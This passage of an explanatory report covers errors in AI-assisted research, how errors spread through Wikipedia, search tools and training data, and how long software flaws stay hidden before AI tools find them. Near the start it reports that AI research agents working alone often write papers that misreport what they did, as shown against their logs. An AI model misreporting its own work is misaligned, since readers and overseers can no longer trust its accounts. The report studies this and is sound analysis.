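Necula had a similar problem. The first version of the Eurostat test included no instructions on how to label rankings or units, but marked answers wrong for using the wrong labels. This lowered measured accuracy by 23 percentage points under one condition. Some published figures for AI errors are therefore likely to be too high, particularly those from new, unaudited tests.

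### The Deloitte report

Outside experiments, there is usually no answer key to check an analysis against. The best-known case of faulty AI-assisted analysis was discovered through its references. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. According to Accounting Times, Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, found that it contained more than a dozen fabricated items attributed to his colleagues.

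A journalist passed on his concerns. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that a deputy secretary called the allegations serious and asked Deloitte to respond by the end of the day. Tadros and Karp (2025) write in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the report cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The corrected version, which appeared on the department's website on a Friday before a long weekend, dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte admitted using AI and refunded over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive.

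Neither the firm nor the department had caught errors that a search would have exposed. Rudge noticed them because he knew his colleagues' work. That knowledge would not have helped him spot a wrong denominator in one of the report's calculations, so the known cases are probably a poor guide to which errors are most common.

### Errors in science before AI

People have made all of these mistakes without AI. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that the economies of countries with public debt above 90 percent of GDP shrank by an average of 0.1 percent a year, and politicians cited the paper to argue for austerity. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, obtained their spreadsheet and saw that a formula left out five countries. He and two colleagues redid the calculation and found that the economies had grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year. The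 formula error accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest came from missing data and how Reinhart and Rogoff had weighted the countries.

Excel converts some gene names into dates, so that SEPT2 becomes 2 September. Researchers warned about this in 2004, but in 2016 Mark Ziemann and colleagues still found such errors in about a fifth of the papers published with gene lists in Excel files.

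Psychology has the best-known record of results that could not be reproduced. The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, repeated 100 published studies and reported in 2015 that 36 percent of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97 percent of the originals. Chance or a difference in the participants can also cause a repeat to fail, so a failure does not prove that the original contained a mistake. Mistakes are also common, however. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 check of roughly 250,000 p-values in psychology, which found that about half of the papers had at least one p-value that did not match the other reported figures.

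Comparing these rates with the 114 failures out of 135 does not show that AI does worse. GPT-6 Astra checked each agent's paper against complete logs of the work, which scientists rarely publish. A psychologist who reported ten sessions but ran nine would pass every check mentioned above. The agents also worked alone, whereas most researchers who use AI read and correct at least some of what it produces. To settle the question, an experiment would need to give similar research tasks to scientists with and without AI, and have auditors examine the data and code without knowing who had used AI.

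The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that, as of late 2026, AI research agents working alone often produce papers that misreport what the agents did, though the best agent does so far less often than the others. Whether this makes the scientific record worse depends on how much of that work people publish unchecked and on how many old and new errors AI helps them find.

### AI tools that look for errors in papers

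AI models are already useful for finding mistakes in published work. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly chosen papers on AI. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83 percent), or more than four per paper, but considered only 86 of the 263 substantive. The checker also found 60 percent of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. If it finds real mistakes at the same rate, the 60 papers contained about 440 mistakes, or about seven each.

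Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, because different systems missed different errors. That combined total is higher than research on models making the same mistakes might suggest. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Unlike a contradiction, an omission doesn't leave two statements for a reader to compare.

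Litvak did not count false alarms, and combining several systems would add to them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false alarms on papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of the flags were clearly false, but flags about mathematics were much less reliable. For the leading systems, 30 percent of these were false in astrophysics papers and 67 percent in machine learning papers, compared with 3 percent of general comments. An editor who finds that most flags about the mathematics in machine learning papers are baseless may stop checking them.

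Cruder tools do worse. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a checker that caught 67 of 68 planted faults in citations and cross-references. When run in full on real papers, it produced about 65 findings per paper. Claude Sonnet classified 14 percent of a sample of 379 findings as true and 60 percent as false. The false findings arose mostly because the checker had failed to find references that exist.

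Litvak points out that nobody knows whether planted errors are easier or harder to find than natural ones. More fundamentally, a reviewer who sees only the finished paper can find a contradiction or a bad formula, but often can't tell that a plausible number came from the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues needed the agent's files to catch the misplaced 1.57. Agents can save every file and log with almost no effort, so their work could be easier to audit than most human research if the people who publish it released those records.

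## How errors spread through shared sources of knowledge

A wrong number in a single paper mostly harms the people who use that paper. It can do far more damage once it reaches a source that many others copy from, such as an encyclopedia, a search engine or the text that developers use to train AI models.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

About two dozen scientific papers mention "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase to two unrelated accidents. When someone digitised two papers from the 1950s, the software ignored the gap between columns and joined "vegetative" on the left to "electron" on the right. Decades later, two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. This was probably a mistranslation of "scanning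 electron microscopy", which makes an image of a tiny object by moving a beam of electrons across it. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

AI models then learned the phrase. The three researchers gave several models passages from the 1950s papers to continue. The early models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 and the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 consistently did. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, an enormous collection of web pages, as the most likely source.

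A Google Scholar search on 15 April 2025 found the phrase in 22 papers. A repeat search now would be less useful because it would also count articles about the mistake.

It is unclear how many of the 22 papers got the phrase from AI. The test used passages from the papers where the scanning error occurred, so it does not show how often a model would suggest the phrase to someone writing about, say, cellulose. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist first noticed the phrase in a 2022 paper. He posted a comment about it that November, the month ChatGPT came out. Most of the papers found in an early search had authors from Iran, and the paper he noticed matched a Farsi advertisement selling authorship. Mistranslation and copying among fake papers could therefore explain many of the early cases, while AI is a more plausible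 cause of the later ones.

Publishers were slow to act. By February 2025 they had retracted one paper and corrected another. Elsevier defended the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a third paper, on bacterial cellulose made from date syrup, as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". It later issued a correction.

### A simple model of spread

Suppose an online encyclopedia gives the wrong boiling point for a solvent, and ten websites copy the figure before an editor corrects the article. Let *R* be the average number of new copies that each copy leads to before someone corrects it. The ten websites are generation 0, the copies made from them are generation 1, and so on:

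Copies in generation *k* = 10 × *R*^*k*

If *R* is below one, each generation is smaller than the last and the error dies out. If *R* is above one, it grows.

| Generation | Copies if *R* = 0.8 | Copies if *R* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 15 |
| 2 | 6 | 23 |
| 5 | 3 | 76 |
| 10 | 1 | 577 |
| All generations to the tenth | 46 | 1,710 |

The editor corrected the encyclopedia before anyone made the copies in generations 1 to 10. The correction stopped an eleventh website from copying the wrong figure from the article, but it didn't change the ten websites that already had it. Even with *R* at 0.8, those ten lead to about 40 more copies before the error disappears.

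*R* is the number of new copies each existing copy produces per year, multiplied by the number of years a copy lasts. If each copy produces one new copy every two years and lasts three years, *R* is 1.5. Finding copies in half the time would lower *R* to 0.75, as would a check that stopped half of all new copies. Checks can therefore end the spread of an error without catching every copy. AI can raise *R* because it makes copying faster, but it can also lower *R* by helping people find copies sooner.

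Sources vary widely around this average. Most web pages lead to no copies, while a Wikipedia article or a training dataset may lead to thousands. *R* can also fall once people notice an error. Screening tools now look for "vegetative electron microscopy", so its *R* may well be below one, but no comparable check limits the spread of a phrase that nobody has noticed. Nobody has measured *R* for errors in AI output, though there is evidence on how such errors get copied and how long they last.

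### Wikipedia

False statements circulated between Wikipedia and the news long before AI. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) describes cases that Dalby documented in 2009, in which journalists repeated something invented on Wikipedia and editors then cited the news stories as proof. AI adds more text to this cycle. The paper also cites a 2024 estimate that more than 5 percent of new Wikipedia articles contained passages that AI had probably written.

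The most careful check of AI-written text on Wikipedia comes from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and academics to edit the site. It brings in about 19 percent of new active editors on the English version. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the organisation ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178, all written after ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month checking those articles against their sources.

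Wiki Education expected fabricated citations but found them in only 7 percent of the flagged articles. In more than two thirds, the articles cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information attributed to them. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence. Such a sentence may still be correct, but a reader cannot confirm it from the source. Wiki Education did not check a matching set of articles written by people, some of which would also have failed, so it is unknown how much AI increased the failure rate.

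AI text on Wikipedia also gets copied within the site. Pangram flagged several drafts because students had started from existing sections that someone else had written with AI. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of systems that generate Wikipedia content, raises a concern about systems that write new articles mainly from other Wikipedia articles, which puts each new article a step further from any outside source.

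Translation carries errors into other languages and can add new ones. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports on the Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit that pays people to translate articles with AI and says it has published more than 1,500. Volunteer editor Ilyas Lebleu checked a few translations and found swapped sources and new sentences with no source. One draft about a French noble family, the La Bourdonnayes, cited a book page that did not mention the family.

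Some sources outside Wikipedia are themselves produced by AI. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026) reports that the French news outlet Next had identified about 1,000 French-language news sites made largely by AI in January 2025, and nearly 20,000 by November 2026. Part of the increase may reflect a longer search. The share of the French population visiting the 250 most popular of these sites rose from 25 percent in October 2025 to almost 40 percent the following April. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of the sites. A reader who checks one of those references may find that it supports Wikipedia's statement, even if an AI system made the statement up.

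### Academic search and retracted papers

Google Scholar covers far more than carefully reviewed journals, so it includes many papers of doubtful origin. R&D World describes a database of 1,054 suspected cases of undeclared AI use in academic literature. It also reports that James Heathers, who investigates scientific misconduct, found the same few odd errors in about 200 papers on Google Scholar. One was "Kolmogorovor", a misspelling of the mathematician Kolmogorov's name. Heathers suspects that a paper mill, a business that sells fake papers, sold variants of one paper. All of them concerned patient data, so a review that pooled them would count one invented study as many independent ones.

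Fabricated references can gain credibility through Google Scholar. It creates entries for some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so someone who searches for an invented title could find an entry for it, with a count of the papers that cite it.

A retracted paper normally stays online with a notice that readers should not rely on it. Scientists often miss or ignore the notice. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 5.4 percent acknowledged the retraction.

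AI tools have had the same problem. Thelwall and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, asked GPT-4o mini to judge the quality of 217 papers that had been widely discussed and then retracted or seriously questioned. They asked 30 times for each paper, and none of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. They also asked the model whether 61 claims from the retracted papers were true, and it said yes about two thirds of the time. GPT-4o mini was a small model and had no search tool, so it could not have known about a retraction that came after its training.

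Tools that search can look up a paper's current status, but only if their developers connect them to retraction data. *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2025) reports a test of four research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without noting the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in a second test two months later it cited 5. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much a correction helps once it reaches the tools people use.

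### AI answers based on AI text

An AI system with a search tool can cite text that another AI system wrote. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Elon Musk's Grok models, opened in October 2025. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) found that the site had copied many articles almost entirely from Wikipedia and that its articles were less carefully sourced than Wikipedia's. In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to just over a dozen questions. A false sentence could pass from Wikipedia to Grokipedia to ChatGPT in this way, and removing it from Wikipedia later would not correct the other two.

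Newspapers may also spread AI errors. University of Maryland researchers ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in the summer of 2025 and found AI text in more than 9 percent, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Two articles that agree are weaker evidence if both reporters asked the same model, though AI text may be accurate and a journalist may have checked it.

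How long an error lasts in an AI system depends on where the system gets it. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports that chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, which has made even obscure articles attractive to people who want to plant false claims. A chatbot that looks up the article for each answer can pick up a correction just as quickly, but a false claim that the chatbot learned in training can remain until the developer finds out and corrects the model.

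### Model collapse

Some researchers have worried that AI text could damage models more generally through model collapse, the loss of quality that occurs when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Rare information is lost first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a disease, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 new sentences. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, a second model trained only on those sentences would not learn about the disease and could not pass it on.

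In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10 percent of the original text in the training data for every round, quality fell only slightly.

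Later work showed how much depends on keeping the real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared two ways of training successive models. In one, each generation's output replaced the previous data. In the other, it was added to everything that came before, including the original human data. For linear regression, a simple statistical method, they could calculate the result exactly. If new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulates, the second batch is only half of the total, the third is a third, and the error each one adds shrinks with the square of that fraction:

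1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

The error therefore never exceeds 1.64 times the first model's error, however many generations follow. Experiments with small language models and image models gave similar results.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring. It showed that even a small fixed share of lower-quality synthetic training data can eventually stop additional data from improving a model. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a bounded error can still be larger than the error of a model trained on clean data. Developers also filter the AI output they train on and, for subjects such as mathematics and programming, keep only answers that pass a check. Models have continued to improve while AI text has spread across the web, so a general collapse looks unlikely as long as developers keep their older data and select new data with care.

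Keeping the original data does not protect a model from specific errors, though. "Vegetative electron microscopy" came from scans of papers written by people, so a developer who kept human text from before ChatGPT would have kept the phrase too.

### How well corrections work

Early warnings seem to prevent many errors from entering Wikipedia. From mid-2025, Wiki Education ran its participants' edits through the AI detector Pangram almost immediately, emailed participants whose edits were flagged and removed flagged text from live articles. Staff had expected from the earlier trend that about 25 percent of participants would add AI text to articles that autumn, but Pangram flagged only 5 percent. There was no comparison group, and some students may have learned to disguise AI text. Wiki Education acknowledges in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) that it cannot tell how much AI text the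 detector misses.

Cleaning up afterwards takes much more work. Wiki Education's staff spent far longer repairing the 178 flagged articles than the editors had probably spent creating them. They proposed deleting some of the worst, but other Wikipedia editors cancelled several of the proposals. In France, volunteers are spending December 2026 removing references to 31 AI-made sites. That is 1.4 percent of the 2,187 such sites that Wikipedia cites, although removing the most cited ones first would cover a larger share of the references. The organisers also want to block such sites from being added again, which would lower *R* for every error those sites publish. Next's judgement of which sites are AI-made appears reliable enough for this, since Wikipedia editors found no false positives when they checked an earlier list of just over 800 sites.

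Deletion rules let editors remove bad text without disproving it sentence by sentence. In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned adding chatbot text to articles, except for translation and light copyediting. Under its rules for the Open Knowledge Association, a translator who gets four warnings within six months for statements that do not match their sources is blocked after the next one. Editors may then delete everything that person added unless someone else takes responsibility for it.

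Editors still need good evidence that AI wrote a page. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models correctly judged about 90 percent of the time whether AI had written an article. If 50 of 1,000 new articles came from AI, a reader with that accuracy would correctly flag 45 of them but also wrongly flag 95 written by people. The AI detector Pangram does much better on ordinary prose, and flagged none of the student work from before ChatGPT. A high detector score alone is still not enough for Wikipedia's fast deletion procedure, as the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) explains in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*.

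In science, Guillaume Cabanac, whose work the dental journal had miscited, built the Problematic Paper Screener. Every week it searches 130 million articles for suspicious phrases, now including "vegetative electron microscopy". It searches published literature, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, though some organisations use its phrase list to check manuscripts. The screener can find only phrases that somebody has already reported. AI developers could filter their training data for the same phrases, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that a simple filter would also remove articles that explain the mistake.

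Comparing each statement with its source would catch errors that nobody has listed. In *Improving Wikipedia verifiability with AI* (2023), Petroni and colleagues tested a system for finding Wikipedia citations that did not support the text and suggesting better ones. Among the 10 percent of citations the system ranked as most doubtful, people preferred its suggestion to the existing source 70 percent of the time. The Open Knowledge Association now has a second model compare each translation with the original, and its founder calls the early results "highly effective" but has given no figures. A Wikipedia volunteer has also built an AI tool for checking sources, which Lebleu says still makes mistakes. Even with a better model, this kind of comparison would miss a false statement that matches a false source, such as an article on one of the 2,187 AI-made news sites.

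## How long flaws stay hidden in widely used software

Software has the best records of how long errors stay hidden. A project's version history records every saved change and its date, and public catalogues list vulnerabilities discovered later. Researchers combine the two to estimate a *fault lifetime*, the time from when a fault is introduced until it is found or fixed. Most of this research covers only vulnerabilities, because ordinary bugs rarely get a catalogue entry.

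### How researchers date a flaw

Researchers usually date a flaw by working backwards from the commit that fixed it, as the Georgia Tech team behind the Vibe Security Radar does. Suppose a commit from June 2024 adds a missing check before a line that copies data. If that line was last changed in March 2019, a simple program would estimate that the flaw had existed for about five years. But if the 2019 change only renamed a variable, the flaw may go back to 2015, and someone has to read the older versions to find out.

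Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, used a program to estimate the average lifetime of vulnerabilities, accepting that it would often misdate individual ones. They tested it on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had already traced, then applied it to 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects. The average lifetime was about four years. It was about two years for Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, and about seven for OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic.

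Even a well-documented flaw can have an unclear lifetime. Developers introduced a flaw into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in 2015. About a year later, someone removed it while tidying the code, without marking it as a security problem. New code brought it back six months later, and developers fixed it within a month. Alexopoulos and colleagues counted the whole period as the flaw's lifetime, because many people install only urgent repairs and would have skipped the tidied code.

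*Security bug lifetime* (Kees Cook, 2016) examines 557 Linux kernel vulnerabilities whose origins Ubuntu's security staff had identified. They lasted roughly five years on average, the same as Jon Corbet had found in 2010. Serious flaws did not come to light sooner: the 34 that Ubuntu rated high lasted 6.4 years on average, compared with 5.0 years for the 186 it rated low. The true overall average is somewhat higher, because the kernel's current version history starts in 2005 and Cook's data give any older flaw that starting date.

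Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, dated flaws by hand in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They found 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, of which 87 (62 percent) were already in the code when the period began. At least 61 percent of the lines in the last version they studied also dated from before the period, so the high share of old vulnerabilities does not mean the old code was worse.

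### Why the averages are too low

Researchers can date only the flaws that someone has found. Suppose developers introduce a batch of flaws in 2016, and each hidden flaw has the same chance of being found in any year. Lifetimes then follow an exponential distribution, which Alexopoulos and colleagues found fits real lifetimes well. The table shows the average lifetime a researcher would measure ten years later from the flaws found by then.

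| True average lifetime | Share found within ten years | Average lifetime of those found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 86% | 3.4 years |
| 20 years | 39% | 4.6 years |
| 100 years | 10% | 4.9 years |

The flaws in the last row stay hidden twenty times as long as those in the first, but the measured average rises by only a year and a half. Real projects contain code of many ages, so the calculation does not apply to them exactly. Still, an average of four or five years is compatible with many flaws staying hidden for decades.

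The age of the code also limits the measured lifetime of its flaws, since a ten-year-old project cannot contain a fifteen-year-old flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average lifetime of repaired flaws rose over the years as the code got older. Better searching can also raise the average. If a new tool uncovers many flaws from the 1990s, the average lifetime of flaws found that year rises.

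### Old flaws that AI helped find in 2026

In autumn 2026, developers and security agencies disclosed several flaws far older than these averages. The flaws made the news partly because of their age, so they are not typical.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70 percent of websites, had been there for decades, according to Sabin (2026) in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*. They were in the code that manages memory and handles errors, which nearly every request to a PHP site uses. They could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, the day the fixes came out.

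PHP had recently had a professional audit, in which the security company Quarkslab spent two months in 2024 reading the code and testing it as it ran, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). Because the budget was limited, the auditors concentrated on the parts they considered most critical. heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* reports that they found 27 vulnerabilities and still gave the code a good overall rating. Even someone who read the faulty code could easily have missed the danger. Researchers at the security company Wiz, quoted by Sabin, said that showing the flaws were exploitable took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps".

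Another flaw was in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build firmware, the software that runs first when a computer is switched on. It affected machines that load their operating system over a network, as many servers do during setup. An attacker who reached such a machine at the right moment could run code on it before the operating system started. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google found the flaw in May with a system built on its Gemini models, and that an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in September. Early reports called the flaw 16 years old because the faulty code had reached one part of the program in November 2010. The two companies then traced the underlying miscalculation to April 2008.

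Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* that maintainers had revised the EDK II code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had tested it by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it failed. Code that runs briefly before the operating system starts is probably awkward to test this way, and people who revise code are usually trying to make a particular change rather than find old flaws. The networking package that contained the flaw had also had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, but that explains only the last three of the eighteen years. Researchers had disclosed nine other flaws in the same package by January 2024, which was a good reason to look for more there.

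The oldest flaws were in EPICS, software that controls equipment at particle accelerators and fusion laboratories. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Long-Hidden Flaws Patched in EPICS Research Facility Control Software* that the American cybersecurity agency CISA disclosed four of them in October, including one critical flaw. The IT Nerd (2026), in *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software*, quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who puts their ages at 14.5 to 31.5 years, which would date the oldest to about 1995. Krell says that Cipher, an autonomous research system from the company Causal Security, took three hours and forty-nine minutes to find them.

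Krell attributes the flaws' age more to priorities than to any failed check. Laboratories wanted software that could hold a particle beam stable for decades. They also go years without installing new versions, because rebuilding a control system means stopping experiments. EPICS controls access partly by the identity a computer reports, without cryptographic proof. This suits a closed laboratory network better than one that outsiders can reach. People who trust everyone on the network have little reason to look for flaws that only an intruder would use.

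### Seeing a defect and recognising that it matters

A PHP core developer had already seen one of the two flaws in 2024, while fixing something else the audit had found. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that someone suggested at the time how an attacker might exploit it. Nobody found a way that worked, and clearer problems took priority.

The security team tried to repair the defect, but one proposed fix would have broken existing programs, another could have made it easier to crash a server, and a third required changes to thousands of extensions maintained by others. The team was small, made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so work stopped and started for months. The PHP Foundation later called the delay "a structural failure".

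On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws. OpenAI, Wiz and the security company Trail of Bits also found them during audits (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Researchers using AI had turned the old bug into a working attack within two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. The PHP Foundation said the reports made the full impact clear, and fixing the flaws became its security team's top priority. A repair that had been stalled since 2024 was ready about ten weeks after Calif's report.

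From 2024 on, this flaw was no longer a latent error in the strict sense, because somebody had noticed it. But nobody knew how much harm it could do, and demonstrating the danger was much harder than seeing the defect. Developers repair a fault they know about only if it seems worth the effort. Most defects in a large program never hurt anyone, so it is reasonable to start with those whose danger someone has demonstrated.

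Even when AI finds no new defects, it could help by showing which known ones are dangerous. Attackers can use it the same way, including on old bug reports that developers have set aside.

The PHP case also shows a weakness in the lifetime figures. A version history records when developers repaired a flaw, but often not when someone first saw it. A study based on that history would count the two years before the repair as hidden time, even though someone had already seen the flaw.

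### Whether enough eyes make all bugs shallow

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that with enough testers and developers, somebody will quickly understand almost any problem and somebody will find the fix obvious. PHP, EDK II and EPICS are all open source, so anyone could have read the faulty code. In PHP, a developer understood the defect, but the fix was still not obvious to anyone.

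Few people may have really looked for these flaws. Millions of people use PHP, but only a small team knows how its memory management works, and most people who depend on EDK II have never heard of it. This is a fair defense of the saying, but it makes the saying hard to test, because any old flaw can then count as proof that too few people looked.

The Linux kernel is a better test, since thousands of developers have worked on it. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a flaw in the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. A researcher found it with a script that went through every kernel source file, including those that nobody finds interesting, each time telling Claude that the bug was probably in that file. Recognising the flaw took a detailed understanding of the file-sharing protocol. Developers probably missed it because each works mainly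 on one part of the kernel and few know that protocol well.

Flaw lifetimes closely follow the age of a project's code, and OpenSSL is about ten years older than Chromium. The difference between the two may therefore not support the saying, even though Google pays many people to work on Chromium. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the introduction of fuzzing did not significantly shorten the lifetimes of memory flaws, the kind it is best at finding. This is weak evidence against fuzzing, because finding old flaws raises the average lifetime.

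People with the right knowledge do find flaws when they examine code carefully, and open code lets more people examine it. But the number of people who use a program, or even work on it, is a poor guide to how much attention any particular line gets.

### Whether the stock of flaws runs down

Finding flaws makes software safer only if it noticeably reduces the number left for attackers. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that it does. He used a standard model of how people find the flaws in one release of a program:

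Flaws found per year = *N* × *b* × *e*^(−*bt*)

*N* is the number of flaws at the start, *b* is the yearly rate at which people find each hidden flaw, and *t* is the time in years. If a program has 100 flaws and *b* is 0.2, people find them at a rate of 20 a year at first. After five years the rate has fallen to about 7, and 37 flaws remain. If the program has 10,000 flaws and *b* is 0.002, the rate also starts at 20 a year, but after five years it is still 19.8, and 9,900 flaws remain.

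If fewer undiscovered flaws remain each year, the number found each year should fall. Rescorla found no convincing fall for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. He did find one for Red Hat 6.2, but other factors could have caused it. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods.

Publishing a flaw also has a cost, because attackers learn about it and many people install the repair late. Rescorla compared publishing with keeping quiet. On his assumptions, publishing reduces the expected damage only if

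*p* × (*C*secret + *C*public) > *C*public

Here *p* is the probability that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw. *C*secret is the damage done while only that attacker and a few associates know about it, and *C*public is the damage done after everyone knows. If the secret attacks would cost $2 million and the public ones $10 million, *p* has to be above 83 percent. In a program with 10,000 hidden flaws, an attacker is unlikely to find that one.

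Ozment and Schechter wrote their OpenBSD study partly to answer Rescorla. The table below groups the 87 oldest flaws by when people reported or repaired them, in periods of about two and a half years.

| Period | Old flaws found |
|---|---|
| May 1998 to late 2000 | 39 |
| Late 2000 to mid-2003 | 33 |
| Mid-2003 to November 2005 | 15 |

The decline was statistically strong but slow. Counting from 1998, it took at least 2.6 years for half of the old flaws to be found, even though the developers had carried out an extensive audit shortly before. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking, so some of the decline may have come from skilled searchers moving on to other software. Their data show that the number of remaining flaws can fall in a carefully maintained system, but not that it usually does.

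A decline in discoveries in 2005 shows that searchers were running out of flaws that the methods of the time could find. Better methods can uncover others, as AI appears to have done. Anthropic alone had reported 5,087 findings to open-source maintainers by 2 November 2026, though some may be false alarms and maintainers had fixed only 629.

AI also weakens Rescorla's assumption that people find flaws in no particular order, so that two searchers would rarely find the same one. He acknowledged that if searchers tended to find the same flaws, another researcher would soon find any flaw that the first kept quiet about. Google and Anthropic found the same EDK II flaw about four months apart, and several teams found the PHP flaws within the same year. If attackers use similar models, *p* may be much higher than Rescorla thought, which strengthens the case for finding and repairing flaws quickly.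 However, a few famous examples do not establish how high *p* is, because teams look hardest at the most important software, and shared discoveries get more attention than flaws that only one team found.

### What old code can tell us about AI-written code

Most AI-written code is too new to have much of a track record. Pull requests from coding agents have grown so fast in 2026 that much of the agents' code is only months old. If its flaws were found at the rate implied by the four-year average, about 12 percent would be known after six months and about 22 percent after a year. The 74 cases that the Georgia Tech team had confirmed by March 2026 would then be a small early sample.

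OpenBSD shows how a short record of reported vulnerabilities can be misleading. The five versions after the first one studied added or changed 3.0 million lines of code, and people had reported 36 vulnerabilities in those lines by the end of 2005. The last five versions added or changed 4.1 million lines, with 4 reported vulnerabilities. The newer code had about a twelfth as many reported vulnerabilities per line. The developers may have improved, but people had also had much less time to find flaws in the newer code.

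Some of the findings may carry over to AI-written code. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in lifetime between types of vulnerability within a project. So even if AI tools introduce a different mix of flaws than people do, the mix alone may not change how long flaws last. But the 11 projects are written mainly in C and C++, and a lot of AI-written code is in languages such as Python and JavaScript.

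The projects are also popular, and their code is public. A company's internal program may have no outside readers, and its flaws may never get a CVE, so such studies would miss them. Code written only by an agent may be more like the EDK II package without a maintainer than like Chromium.

The figures for vulnerabilities do not apply to every kind of fault. Rescorla cites a study by Chou and colleagues that found that bugs in general lasted an average of 1.8 years in the Linux and BSD kernels. Ordinary bugs may last less time than vulnerabilities because more of them cause visible trouble in normal use.

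The biggest difference is in the tools for finding flaws. Nobody could ask an AI system to check the EDK II code in 2008, but a developer today can have a model search new code on the day an agent writes it. If a system like Cipher needs only a few hours, many companies could run one before each release. Flaws that such tools recognise should then last days or weeks instead of years. Companies would also have to deal with false alarms, which can't be estimated from the time it took to find the EPICS flaws.

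The remaining flaws would be those the tools miss. The measured average lifetime could then fall to a few weeks, because it would include only flaws that have been found.

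## Whether consequential errors reveal themselves in use

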